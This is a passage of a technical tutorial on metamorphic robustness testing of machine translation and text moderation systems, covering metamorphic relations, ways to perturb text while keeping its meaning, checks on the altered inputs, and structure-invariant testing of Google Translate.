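# Metamorphic robustness testing of machine translation and text moderation systems

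## What metamorphic testing is, and why translation and moderation need it

Metamorphic testing tests software when the tester does not know the correct output in advance. The tester runs a program on one input, alters the input in a controlled way, runs the program again, and checks whether the two outputs are related as expected. For example, changing Tuesday to Thursday in "The meeting is on Tuesday" should change only the day in the translation. Similarly, a filter that blocks an insult should still block it when someone replaces one of the letters with a digit. The tester can make both checks without a reference translation or a set of labelled messages.

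Computer scientists devised metamorphic testing in 1998 for ordinary programs such as search routines and route finders. Around 2018 researchers began to apply it to machine translation. They later applied it to the software that detects harmful text on social media sites and, more recently, to guard models, which judge whether a language model's input or output is safe. Much of this work is called robustness testing. In *Metamorphic Robustness Testing of Google Translate*, Lee, Zhou and Tse (2020) use the term for tests of how software copes with erroneous or unanticipated input, as opposed to tests of whether it is correct on well-formed input. Other researchers also use it for tests on well-formed sentences, since changing one word can spoil a translation even when the sentence remains grammatical.

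### The oracle problem

A test has an input, a system under test (the translator, moderation service or other program being tested), an output, and a way to decide whether the output is correct, called a test oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". This is correct because 1900 is divisible by 100 but not by 400, and a programmer can write that calendar rule directly into the test.

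For much software, no such rule is available, and testers call this the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, describe it as a bottleneck in automating tests. Programs can generate test inputs almost without limit, but without an automatic oracle, a person has to check the outputs.

Translation is hard to test because a sentence has many good translations. *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) gives the example of "10 years from now" and "after 10 years", which are interchangeable although their structures differ. A test that accepted only one of them would mark the other wrong. A bilingual reader can judge both, but too slowly to keep up with a system like Google Translate, which was already handling more than 100 billion words a day in 2016.

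Checking a moderation system's output also takes human work, even though the output is often just a label, because people have to decide the correct label for each new post. While developing MTTM, a set of tests for moderation software, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) had three annotators label each of 2,000 messages and used the majority label. That took 6,000 judgements. At its 2020 rate of 500 million posts a day, Twitter received 2,000 posts in about a third of a second.

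The people who rely on a translation usually have no oracle either, because they cannot read the original. In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post in which he had written "good morning" in Arabic with a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer. Smith (2017) reported in *Israel police mistakenly arrest Palestinian man for writing ‘good morning’ on Facebook* that Facebook's automatic translation turned the greeting into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. A police spokeswoman confirmed to The Times of Israel that officers had arrested him on suspicion of incitement. They discovered the mistake while questioning him and released him after a few hours. Magid (2017) reported in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* that the colloquial Arabic for "good morning to you all" differs by a single letter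 from "hurt them".

The mistranslation was only one cause of this harm. The police also saw a threat in the bulldozer, a kind of vehicle that attackers had used before, and no Arabic-speaking officer looked at the post before the arrest. Still, a reader who knew no Arabic could not have told from the translation alone that it was wrong.

### A relation in place of an answer

Barr and colleagues count metamorphic testing among the ways to build a partial oracle, one that yields a verdict on some inputs and none on the rest. Its central element is the metamorphic relation: a rule saying that if two or more inputs are related in a given way, their outputs must be related in a given way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the rule as an implication:

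Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), where n ≥ 2

Here f is the system under test, the x's are its inputs, Rᵢ is the input relation, and Rₒ is the output relation. In most tests n is 2. The tester applies an alteration, or perturbation, to a source input x₁ to obtain a follow-up input x₂. If the input relation holds but the output relation does not, the pair of outputs is a violation.

A program that squares numbers should return the same result for x and −x, so the input relation is x₂ = −x₁ and the output relation is f(x₂) = f(x₁). A tester who doesn't know the square of 48,271.93 can still run the program on that number and its negative, and if the results differ, the program has a bug. If the programmer wrote "double" instead of "square", the program would turn 3 into 6 and −3 into −6, which violates the relation. But a program that only removes the minus sign would turn both 3 and −3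 into 3, which is wrong but satisfies the relation. Every correct program must satisfy the relation, but some incorrect programs do too.

*Retromorphic Testing* (Yu and Guo, 2023) gives a less artificial example of a missed bug, in a program for the discrete Fourier transform, a calculation that turns a series of measurements into a series of frequency components. Given the input [1, 0, 1, 0], the program returns [2, 1, 0, 0] instead of the correct [2, 0, 2, 0]. In a correct transform, adding a constant to the first measurement adds the same constant to every component. When the tester adds 1 to the first measurement, the program returns [3, 2, 1, 1], which is 1 more in each place, so the relation holds and the test misses the bug.

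The relation for squaring is a theorem, so any violation is an error, but relations for language are less certain. For example, a tester might take "Tom likes Nike" as the source input and replace the name to get "Anna likes Nike". The translations should differ only in the name. If a French translator returns "Tom aime Nike" and "Anna ressemble à Nike", it has mistaken "likes" for "is like" in the second sentence, and a tester who knows no French can see that more than the name has changed. But the same relation fails in Russian for "Tom bought a car" and "Anna bought a car". Russian past-tense verbs agree with the gender of the subject, so the correct translations differ in the verb as well as the name. A violation like this, which human inspection shows is not an error of the system under test, is called a false alarm.

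An Instagram user once ran a test of this kind by hand. 404 Media reported that his profile contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag emoji and an Arabic phrase of praise to God. Instagram translated this as "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom." When he removed the word and the flag, the translation became "Thank God." Nothing in the original profile accounted for most of the seven words that disappeared from the translation.

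For moderation, let the source input be the post "You are an idiot" and the follow-up input "You are an id1ot". Any reader recognises the insult in both, so both should get the same label. A relation that requires the output to stay the same is an invariance relation. If the filter flags "idiot" but allows "id1ot", the pair violates the relation. If it allows both, the relation holds and the test misses the error, unless the tester already knows that the filter should flag the source post. If the edit should change the output, as when a threat becomes a promise not to hurt anyone, testers need a difference relation.

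A violation also doesn't show which output is wrong. Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether one sentence follows from another, using two versions of the question, one a paraphrase of the other. The model answered "neutral" to one version and "entailment" to the other. A tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the correct one. A person had to read the text to establish that "neutral" was correct, because it described a man playing music, and he might have been playing at home, not performing. In *Metamorphic testing*, Segura, Towey and colleagues (2018) consider it one of the method's main strengths that a tester can know a program is faulty without being able to say whether a particular output is correct.

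Metamorphic testing is attractive in practice because much of the work can be automated. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, break a test into four phases: obtain source inputs, transform them into follow-up inputs, run the system on all of them, and check the relation. Once someone has written the relation, a computer can do all four, so the tester can apply it to as much unlabelled text as they can collect. People still have to choose a relation that holds and read the violations.

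### From shortest paths to translation

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to make further use of test cases that pass. Testers paid attention to the cases that exposed an error and usually did nothing more with the others. In the proposed method, the tester assumes that the program still has a bug even though its output looks correct, and uses that input and output to build a new test aimed at the bug. Chen and colleagues also wanted the method to work after release, when a program handles far too much data for anyone to verify.

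Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a sizable network, it is difficult to confirm that a path is the shortest. But if every link runs in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. In their example, a faulty program reported a distance of 34 from point c to point a, by way of d and b. They revealed the fault by swapping the endpoints and running the legs from c to b and from b to a separately. They add that the swap doesn't work on a network with one-way links, so even in this early work, testers had to know the subject well enough to say when a relation holds.

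Language came late. Cho and colleagues searched the literature from 1998 onward, sifted 1,024 papers, and found 44 that stated explicit relations for systems working on natural language. None of the 44 appeared before 2018. (The search left out papers concerned only with bias.)

Two later papers, *SemMT* (2020) and *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024), credit the first application to machine translation to Pesu, Zhen and colleagues (2018), in *A Monte Carlo Method for Metamorphic Testing of Machine Translation Services*. Their relation used intermediate languages. They tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and the Chinese service Youdao from English into eight languages, and collected 33,600 observations from 100,800 translations. This works out to three translations per observation, which fits a comparison between a direct translation and one that passes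 through another language. Indo-European languages tended to do better than the others. Google Translate's output satisfied the relation most closely for all eight target languages, though no one graded the translations themselves.

Later the same year Sun and Zhou (2018), in *Metamorphic testing for machine translations*, tested Google's and Microsoft's English-to-Chinese translation without a human assessor or reference translation. They took short subject-verb-object sentences, such as "Mike loves to eat KFC", and swapped the name or the brand to produce follow-up inputs such as "Mouse loves to eat KFC". They counted a violation if the translation changed by more than one word. He et al. later objected that this narrow pattern leaves out most sentences people write, and developed structure-invariant testing to cover a wider range.

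Research on metamorphic testing has increased considerably since large language models arrived. The 2026 survey by Zheng and colleagues, including Chen, who also worked on the 1998 paper, covers 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing and language models. The number of such studies grew fastest after 2024.

### How the systems under test work

A neural machine translation system is a network of numerical weights that developers adjust by training it on sentences paired with their translations. In the usual design, an encoder converts the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder produces the translation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the encoded sentence and the tokens it has already produced. A mechanism called attention determines how much each part of the source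 sentence counts at that step. No line of code contains a rule for translating "likes", so a tester cannot find the mistake by reading the program. Because each token in the translation depends on the whole source sentence, changing "Tom" to "Anna" can change how the system translates the verb.

A large language model translates by a more general method. Its developers train it on enormous quantities of text to predict the next token, then train it to follow instructions. The user gives it a prompt, such as "Translate this into French", along with the sentence, and the model continues the text. Cho and colleagues insist that the prompt stay identical for the source and follow-up inputs, since a change in the prompt might otherwise explain a difference between the outputs. The output can also vary when the input has not changed. Many systems pick each token partly at random, and Zheng and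 colleagues note that some variation can remain even when the system always takes the most probable token, because of the underlying software and hardware. It therefore makes sense to run the source input more than once before attributing a difference to the perturbation, although Cho and colleagues did not find this variation a major concern in their own experiments.

Moderation systems classify text instead of producing it. Wang and colleagues describe the typical commercial system as a neural network combined with hand-written rules; Baidu's, for instance, pairs a network with a huge list of banned words. When the system detects harmful content, it blocks the text or puts a warning in front of it. The network computes a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and the operator sets a threshold above which the system flags the text. If the threshold is 0.7, and "You are an idiot" scores 0.92 while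 "You are an id1ot" scores 0.55, the system flags the first post and lets the second through. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch both, but it would also flag more posts that are merely blunt. The operator therefore has to balance misses (harmful text that the system lets through) against wrongful flags (harmless text that it marks as harmful).

The threshold also affects the test. At a threshold of 0.7, a perturbation that lowers a score from 0.99 to 0.71 produces no violation, because the label stays the same, but one that lowers a score from 0.71 to 0.69 does. Two testers could run the same posts through the same network at different thresholds and report quite different numbers of violations, so a count means little unless the report also gives the threshold.

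### Benchmarks, attacks and second opinions

Developers usually evaluate both kinds of system with a benchmark, a fixed set of inputs with human-prepared answers. For translation, they commonly compute a score such as BLEU, which measures how far short runs of words in the output overlap with a reference translation. He and colleagues point out that BLEU can easily miss grammatical errors and that every new kind of text needs new references. Sun and Zhou add that BLEU is unreliable on short sentences. Metamorphic testing needs no references, but it can miss errors that a reference would reveal. For example, a translator that drops the same clause from every version of a sentence violates no invariance relation.

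An adversarial attack searches for an input that breaks a particular model. The attacker needs only one success and keeps altering the text until the output is wrong, often using the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. A metamorphic tester typically chooses the kind of perturbation beforehand, applies it to many source inputs and reports how often the relation fails, without needing access to the model's internals. The two methods can overlap. If a tester picks perturbations because they are known to fool filters, the test partly resembles an attack, and its failure rate does not estimate how often ordinary users will meet the error.

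The last related technique is differential testing, which Yu and Guo explain runs one input through two programs, whereas metamorphic testing runs two inputs through one program. Differential testing works well for compilers, which should produce equivalent results from the same source code. But two translation systems can disagree and both be right, and two moderation services may enforce different policies. Agreement is not much more reliable as evidence. Mughal and Bilal stress that the comparison is only as strong as the second system is independent of the first, and translation systems trained on much of the same text may well make the same mistake.

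## Writing a relation and making altered inputs that keep their meaning

A tester starts by writing down what the perturbation will change and what it must preserve. The relation "swap a word for a synonym and the output should stay the same" holds for some systems but not others. A sentiment classifier should give a "good" film and an "excellent" film the same label, but a translator should usually translate the two words differently. Mistakes at this stage look like failures of the system under test. Cho and colleagues reviewed the false alarms in their tests of language models and found that the most common cause was a faulty alteration of the input.

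### Meaning, label and readability

A follow-up input can keep the meaning of the source, keep its correct label, and stay recognisable to a human reader. It can do one of these without the others, though testers often call all three "preserving semantics".

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, describe an edit that keeps a passage's meaning but can change its correct label. The edit replaces "why" with "wherefore" in the input to a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English.

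An edit can also change the facts without changing the correct label. In *AEON*, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) give the example of a review by someone who watched a movie at home and found it nice, edited so that the viewing took place in a cinema. The review is still positive, so the pair is fine for testing a sentiment classifier. But if the system has to decide whether the review supports the claim "I went out for the movie", the correct answer changes from contradiction to entailment. A relation therefore has to specify the task as well as the edit.

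Synonyms can differ in strength. Zheng and colleagues illustrate an invariance relation with "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent", which works because their system has only three labels (positive, negative and neutral). The relation would fail for a system that predicts star ratings. It is also risky for a moderation filter, since a site could reasonably allow "I dislike you" but forbid "I loathe you".

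Readers can understand misspelled words that no dictionary lists, such as the insult "id1ot". Morris and colleagues point out that a misspelled text keeps its meaning only as long as readers can correct it. Their garbled line of Shakespeare, "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?", is near that limit. A text can also be perfectly readable and still look tampered with. This matters for a phishing email, which has to look genuine, but not for an insult, which is still insulting when obviously disguised.

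A usable relation for a moderation filter might be that the filter should give two posts the same label if they differ only in spelling and a reader recognizes the same words in both. Someone has to check that a reader does recognize the same words, because the relation applies only in that case.

### Five ways to alter a text

**Synonym lists** let a program replace a word with an alternative from a table. This takes very little computation, and a short table that a person has checked is fairly unlikely to change the meaning. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, used a predefined table on about 200 reviews, and the classifier's label never changed. To cover more vocabulary, many tools build the table from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words so that words from similar contexts lie close together.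 *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) describes how this can make pairs like "hot" and "cold" or "cat" and "dog" look like synonyms, because they occur in similar contexts. The attack tool TextFooler uses embeddings adjusted to push opposites apart. In an example from Morris and colleagues, it still changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one, and the film's "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike".

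**Masked language models** learn to fill a gap in a sentence from the words on both sides. The tester hides a word and replaces it with one of the model's suggestions. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) uses BERT, a widely used model of this kind, because its suggestions suit the context and usually leave a fluent sentence. This takes a modest amount of computation, since a small model has to run for each gap. But a word can fit the gap and still change the sentence's meaning. One tool in Huang and colleagues' study replaced "British action" with "Welsh action", which is grammatical and on topic but refers to a different country.

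In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to read altered reviews to test whether the edits had preserved their meaning. For two masked-model tools, BAE and CLARE, readers chose the original sentiment only 55.4% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. The figure was 71.1% for BERT-ATTACK, 85.9% for TextFooler and 88.8% for unaltered reviews. The study used only altered reviews that had changed the classifier's answer. This makes the tools look worse than they are, because an edit that turns praise into criticism *should* change a good classifier's answer, so reviews whose meaning changed are overrepresented in the sample.

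To add **character noise**, a program deletes, swaps or replaces letters, or inserts digits and symbols that resemble them. This needs no model, and anyone can reproduce the output with the same random seed. Some of the eleven relations in MTTM, the moderation tests introduced earlier, disguise text this way. Noise spoils a text when it makes a word unreadable or turns it into another word. For example, one wrong letter turns "I can now come" into "I can not come". *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) lists misspellings that change the meaning among the causes of false alarms, but testers often don't check for them. The rules in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) never add, remove or reorder content words, so its experiments keep the original labels without verifying each altered text.

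**Back-translation** paraphrases a sentence by translating it into another language and back. Morris and colleagues cite work from 2018 that generated paraphrases with machine translation systems. The method can change the whole structure of a sentence, but it is slower than using a word list because each text needs two translations. Distinctions that the intermediate language does not mark may get lost. For example, Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so "She is a doctor" can come back as "He is a doctor". Idioms can also come back as literal translations. If the system under test is a translator, the tester should use a different translator to make the paraphrases, or the tested system's errors will get into the test inputs.

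**Paraphrase by a language model.** The tester instructs a large language model to reword the text without changing its meaning. This method gives the most natural results but takes the longest. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026), making and checking each rewrite took 4.71 seconds with a locally run model, compared with 0.22 seconds for a simple rule.

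Language models paraphrase well when they can reword freely. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), one judge model rejected 2.4% of 250 paraphrases by Claude, and another rejected 8.0%. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), a majority of three human annotators found that 324 of 328 reworded instructions still asked for the same task, and the three were unanimous on 289. The annotators finished before anyone ran the system on the instructions, so this sample doesn't have the bias towards spoiled texts that Dyrmishi and colleagues' sample has.

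Altered inputs typically go wrong by changing the strength of a statement, especially when the instructions are strict. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, asked a model to add or remove negations in product reviews without changing any fact or the strength of the opinion. The model made sensible edits, such as replacing "doesn't work" with "fails", but also weakened "one-of-a-kind" to "not ordinary". Two other models rated a sample of the negation edits that had passed the study's checks; one rated 12% of them wrong and the other 22%.

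### Checking that the alteration worked

The easiest check is a similarity score. A model converts each text into an embedding, a single list of numbers for the whole text. The program then computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The tester keeps every pair that scores above some threshold.

These similarity scores depend heavily on wording. Changing one word can reverse an instruction, whereas an honest paraphrase may replace nearly every word. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a working filter meant to stop rewrites that changed an instruction, and found that it stopped none of 56 harmful changes. "Withhold the study drug" became "Administer the study drug" with a similarity of 0.96, far above the filter's threshold of 0.60. A stricter threshold does not necessarily help. In an example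 from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating a long sentence gives a higher similarity (0.98) than adding the words "very well" to it (0.96).

Frias's audit is small, and it does not condemn all embeddings. When reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine setups told them apart fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen good pair scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

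Similarity scores are more useful for single-word swaps, provided that people set the thresholds. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose minimum similarities of 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. On three sets of reviews, readers rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that TextFooler's edits kept the meaning. With the added checks, the average ratings rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18, and the share of reviews on which TextFooler fooled the classifier fell from at least 85% to less than 14%. Much of the classifier's apparent weakness had therefore depended on edits that these checks rejected, though the strict thresholds probably removed some fair tests too.

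An entailment model estimates the probability that one text follows from another. Testers should run it in both directions, because "The acting was superb" implies that the acting was good, but not the reverse. This should catch both lost and added information, but the model may perform poorly on unfamiliar text. Frias reports that one entailment model had an AUROC of 0.83 on one set of rewrites and 0.53 on another, written separately. The second set had only 40 items, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

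A tester can also ask a large language model whether two texts mean the same thing, but the wording of the question matters. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that the usual definition of a paraphrase, "alternative expressions of the same meaning", was too broad for reliable judgements, and describes a stricter prompt that accepts only the top score of 5.

Klein tested two judge models by planting errors in edits that both had approved. When the planted error made a product review's opinion clearly stronger or weaker, one judge still accepted 58% to 68% of the edits. Requiring the second judge to agree lowered this to between 16% and 18%, and both judges accepted only 6% to 8% of the edits that reversed the opinion. On restaurant reviews with human labels, 94% of the pairs that both judges accepted were correct, but requiring both to agree also meant rejecting half of the good edits. Planting errors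 is a precaution that takes little effort, and *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes software that automates a similar test, with some rewrites that should change a judge's verdict and others that should not.

Human raters remain the standard for the other checks, but their answers depend on the question. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, asked raters whether the altered and original sentences were similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. The average score on film reviews was 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, and TextFooler averaged 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. They argue that people will call two sentences "similar" merely because few words differ. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people evaluate individual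 word substitutions and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. The studies also used different samples, so the wording of the questions may not explain the whole gap, but readers can learn very little from a report that states only that "humans confirmed the edits".

Raters checking a label or a disguise should see the altered text without the original, as they did in the main part of Dyrmishi and colleagues' questionnaire, which showed one text at a time. "Id1ot" is easy to decode when "idiot" is printed beside it, but users of a website see only the disguised version. The raters also read unaltered reviews and disagreed with the official label on 11% of them. Without such controls, a tester will blame the perturbation for ordinary disagreement.

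To check whether the meaning has changed, raters need both texts and a written rule. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) has a good rule to follow. Its annotators accept a reworded question only if the key entities, relations, conditions and intent are unchanged.

### AEON: scoring test cases automatically

Huang and colleagues combined several of these ideas in AEON, a program that scores test cases before anyone spends time on them. To find out how bad existing test cases were, they first made 8,000 altered texts using four generation tools and five datasets. Of these texts, 3,262 produced apparent errors in the systems under test. Three people assessed each error in a sample of 500.

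In 44% of the sample, the correct label had changed, so the reported error was a false alarm. Raters found that 71% of the texts had lost the original meaning and 57% were unnatural; only 15% had neither fault. At least 27% of the texts (71% minus 44%) therefore changed their meaning but kept their label, and could still serve as tests of that particular task. The 44% applies to reported errors, not to all 8,000 texts. It implies that roughly 1,800 of the 3,262 reported errors were real. The paper's figure of 1,435 is actually the number of false alarms.

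AEON gives each text two scores, one for meaning and one for naturalness. The difficulty with meaning is that a single changed word barely affects the similarity of two long sentences. AEON therefore lines up the two texts, finds each place where they differ, and cuts out a window of five tokens around it. It computes the cosine similarity of each pair of windows and of the two complete texts, then combines them:

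meaning score = 0.1 × lowest window + 0.2 × average window + 0.7 × whole text

The window also supplies context. One test case changed an iPhone that was "100% charged" to one that was "100% indicted". The two words are synonyms in law, and only the neighbouring words show that the legal sense is wrong here.

To score naturalness, AEON hides each token in turn and finds the probability BERT assigns to it in that position. The score is 0.6 times the lowest probability plus 0.4 times the average, so one very odd word is enough to lower it.

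Another test case changed a "powerful" piece of filmmaking to a "terrible" one. The sentence still reads well, and its naturalness score of 0.22 just clears the threshold of 0.21. But AEON discards it because its meaning score is 0.58, well below the 0.87 required for sentiment tests. The meaning threshold is 0.90 for entailment and 0.91 for deciding whether two questions are equivalent.

Filtering with AEON reduced the share of reports that were false alarms from 44% to 26.2%. Huang and colleagues likely set the thresholds on the same cases, in which case the filter would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

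### Using explanations to choose the word

AEON filters test cases after another tool has made them. Chen and Besenk studied whether a tester could also choose better alterations by changing the words that the system under test relies on most. They tested four small classifiers on film reviews, news stories and GitHub issues (reports and questions about software). They started only from texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so if an alteration doesn't change the correct label but the prediction changes, the new prediction is wrong.

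The most effective way to choose a word was occlusion. The program masks each word in turn and measures how far the classifier's score for its original answer falls:

importance of word t = f(x) − f(x without t)

Next, a language model weakens or removes the most important word, or adds a distracting one. The altered text must then pass two checks. The entailment probability between the original and altered texts must exceed 0.08 in both directions, and, as a test of fluency, the altered text must not be much less probable than the original under GPT-2, a small language model. Chen and Besenk combined each of four ways of choosing the word (occlusion, two other explanation methods and random choice) with each of five ways of altering the text, giving 20 configurations.

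They report that the guided method found 2.30 times as many verified failures as simple rules did. A verified failure is a changed prediction on a text that passed both checks. The guided method's rate was 4.63% when the language model weakened or removed the chosen word and 2.76% when it added a distraction, an average of 3.70%. The three rule-based methods averaged 1.61%.

Most of that gain comes from the rewriting rather than the explanations. When the program picked words at random and the language model did the same rewriting, the rates were 3.91% and 2.67%, still about twice the rule-based average. Using the explanations to pick words gave a small but statistically clear improvement for weakening or removing words, and no clear improvement for adding distractions.

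The checks made a much larger difference. Without them, deleting the most important word from film reviews changed the predictions of DistilBERT, one of the four classifiers, 17.57% of the time. With them, the figure was 1.71%, so a tester who skipped the checks would have reported about ten times as many failures.

The filter may be too lenient. Its entailment threshold of 0.08 is very low, and Chen and Besenk chose it by looking at where the number of retained failures began to drop, not by consulting human ratings. In one of their examples, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The altered sentence scores 0.65, well above the threshold, although many readers would now call it negative.

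The filter did better overall when judged against human ratings. Raters found that 179 of the 189 altered texts that passed the entailment check had kept their label. But so had 66 of the 108 that it rejected, so the check discards many usable tests. The combined filter also passed too many texts with randomly inserted words. It accepted 31.4% of them, while raters found only 8.6% both fluent and faithful to the label.

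In one surviving failure, removing "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic. The agency's name has no bearing on whether a story is about business, so the classifier had evidently learned to use it as a shortcut.

### Four follow-ups to one insult

Suppose a moderation filter is supposed to flag personal insults, and the source input is "Get lost, you worthless idiot." The relation is that any follow-up which still insults the person addressed should get the same label. Four of the methods might produce these:

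| Follow-up input | Method | Same meaning? | Still a personal insult? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get lost, you w0rthless id1ot. | Character noise | Yes, once decoded | Yes |
| Get lost, you lovable idiot. | Masked language model | No | Doubtful |
| You have lost your way, you worthless idiot. | Back-translation | No | Yes |
| Please go away, that was not very clever. | Language-model paraphrase | Weaker | Doubtful |

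The tester should keep the first. Readers will understand it without seeing the original, so a filter that lets it through has missed an insult.

Testers have to discard the second altered input, even though it differs from the source by one word and might well get a high similarity score. "Lovable idiot" sounds like teasing between friends, so a filter that allows it may be right.

The third is a bad paraphrase because back-translation rendered "get lost" literally. A tester can still keep it for testing a moderation system, since "worthless idiot" remains and the post is still abusive. A tester checking a translator would discard it, because the two sentences need different translations.

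The fourth edit sounds the most natural, but the tester should discard it because it criticises a remark instead of the person, and many sites would allow that. The tester should decide whether each of the four edits is valid before running the filter, since it is tempting to judge an edit valid once it has produced a failure.

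## Testing a translator by comparing sentence structure

A test of a translator can change the meaning of a sentence, unlike the edits to the insult, which had to preserve meaning because the correct label depends on it. If "smart people" becomes "tall people" in the source sentence, the translation should change too, but its grammar should stay the same. Pinjia He and colleagues built structure-invariant testing on this expectation, using an invariance relation that applies to the structure of the output rather than its words. When two source sentences differ only in one noun or adjective, their translations should have the same grammatical structure.

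Their opening example is the sentence "I live on campus with smart people" and two altered versions, which have "cute" or "tall" in place of "smart". In 2019 Google Translate turned the three into Chinese as follows:

| Adjective in the source sentence | Google's translation | What the translation means |
|---|---|---|
| smart | 我和聪明的人住在校园里。 | The speaker lives on campus with smart people. |
| cute | 我和可爱的人住在校园里。 | The speaker lives on campus with cute people. |
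| tall | 我住在校园里，身材高大。 | The speaker lives on campus and is tall. |

The first two translations are correct. The third omits the other people and wrongly describes the speaker as tall. Even someone who reads no Chinese can see that the third sentence has a comma in the middle and a different order of characters. Structure-invariant testing quantifies such differences in sentence structure.

### From a source sentence to a report

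The tester supplies a list of ordinary sentences in the source language, without translations. The program hides one noun or adjective at a time, uses BERT, the gap-filling model described earlier, to generate replacements, and keeps those with the same part of speech as the hidden word. He and colleagues did not replace other kinds of word, to avoid ungrammatical sentences. They chose BERT over word embeddings, which ignore the rest of the sentence and could turn "a fork in the road" into "a plate in the road". BERT makes fewer such mistakes, though it still turned "on the way" into "on the fact".

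The system under test then translates the original and every altered version. In the experiment, 200 source sentences led to 2,012 translations, about ten for each.

Next, a parser (a program that works out the grammar of a sentence) analyses each translation, which here is in Chinese. The method therefore only works for target languages that have a good parser.

Finally, the program measures the structural distance between each altered sentence's translation and the original's translation. It keeps the altered sentences whose distance exceeds a threshold and ranks them by distance. If any remain, it reports an "issue", which contains the original sentence, the altered sentences with the largest distances, and all their translations. Each original sentence produces at most one issue. The report has to include the original because its translation may be the wrong one.

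The run on Google Translate took just under 25 minutes, all but 71 seconds of which was spent waiting for translations. Most of the effort comes afterwards, when someone who knows both languages reads the issues.

### Calculating the distance

The crudest way to compare two translations is to count the fewest character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. The "cute" translation is 2 edits away from the "smart" one, and the "tall" translation is 10 edits away. That works here, but "On Friday, we went to the movies" and "We went to the movies on Friday" are also far apart by this measure, and a translator may reasonably choose either order.

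A parser avoids this problem by ignoring where a phrase stands. There are two common kinds of parse. A constituency parse divides a sentence into nested phrases. In "Our team is finding bugs in machine translation systems", "our team" is a noun phrase, and "in machine translation systems" is a prepositional phrase inside a larger verb phrase. A dependency parse links individual words and labels each link. "Team" is the subject of "finding", "bugs" is its object, "our" marks whose team it is, and "machine" and "translation" form a compound with "systems". Every word except the root, which is the main word of the sentence, depends on exactly one other word.

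For either kind, the program counts how many times each type of phrase or link occurs and adds up the differences:

distance(A, B) = Σᵣ |nᵣ(A) − nᵣ(B)|

Here A and B are the two translations, and nᵣ is the number of times that type r occurs. For the campus sentences, a dependency parse by hand gives these counts, leaving out punctuation:

| Type of link | "Smart" | "Cute" | "Tall" | Difference between "smart" and "tall" |
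|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root (住, "live") | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Subject of a verb or adjective | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Noun attached to the verb ("people", "campus") | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Word marking such a noun (和 "with", 在 "at", 里 "inside") | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Adjective describing a noun | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Particle 的, which ties the adjective to the noun | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second clause joined to the first | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

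The "smart" and "cute" columns are identical, so their distance is 0. The distance between "smart" and "tall" is 6. The "tall" translation has a second subject because its last part reads, word for word, "build tall".

The exact distance depends on the parser. The character 和 can mean "and" as well as "with", and a parser that read the subject as "I and smart people" would produce a distance of 4. Pinjia He, the first of the method's three inventors, gives 0 for "cute" and 3 for "tall" in the slides of a Chinese-language talk, *面向自然语言处理软件的蜕变测试研究* (贺, 2023), but doesn't show the parses. In all these versions, "cute" is closer than "tall". He and colleagues used a small threshold in their main experiment, and they suggest 4 as its value. The program reports only distances above the threshold, so it would report the mistranslation at a distance of 6 but not at 4 or 3.

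Counting also ignores which noun is the subject and which is the object. "The dog chased the man" and "The man chased the dog" have one subject and one object each, so their distance is 0.

### Two hundred news sentences

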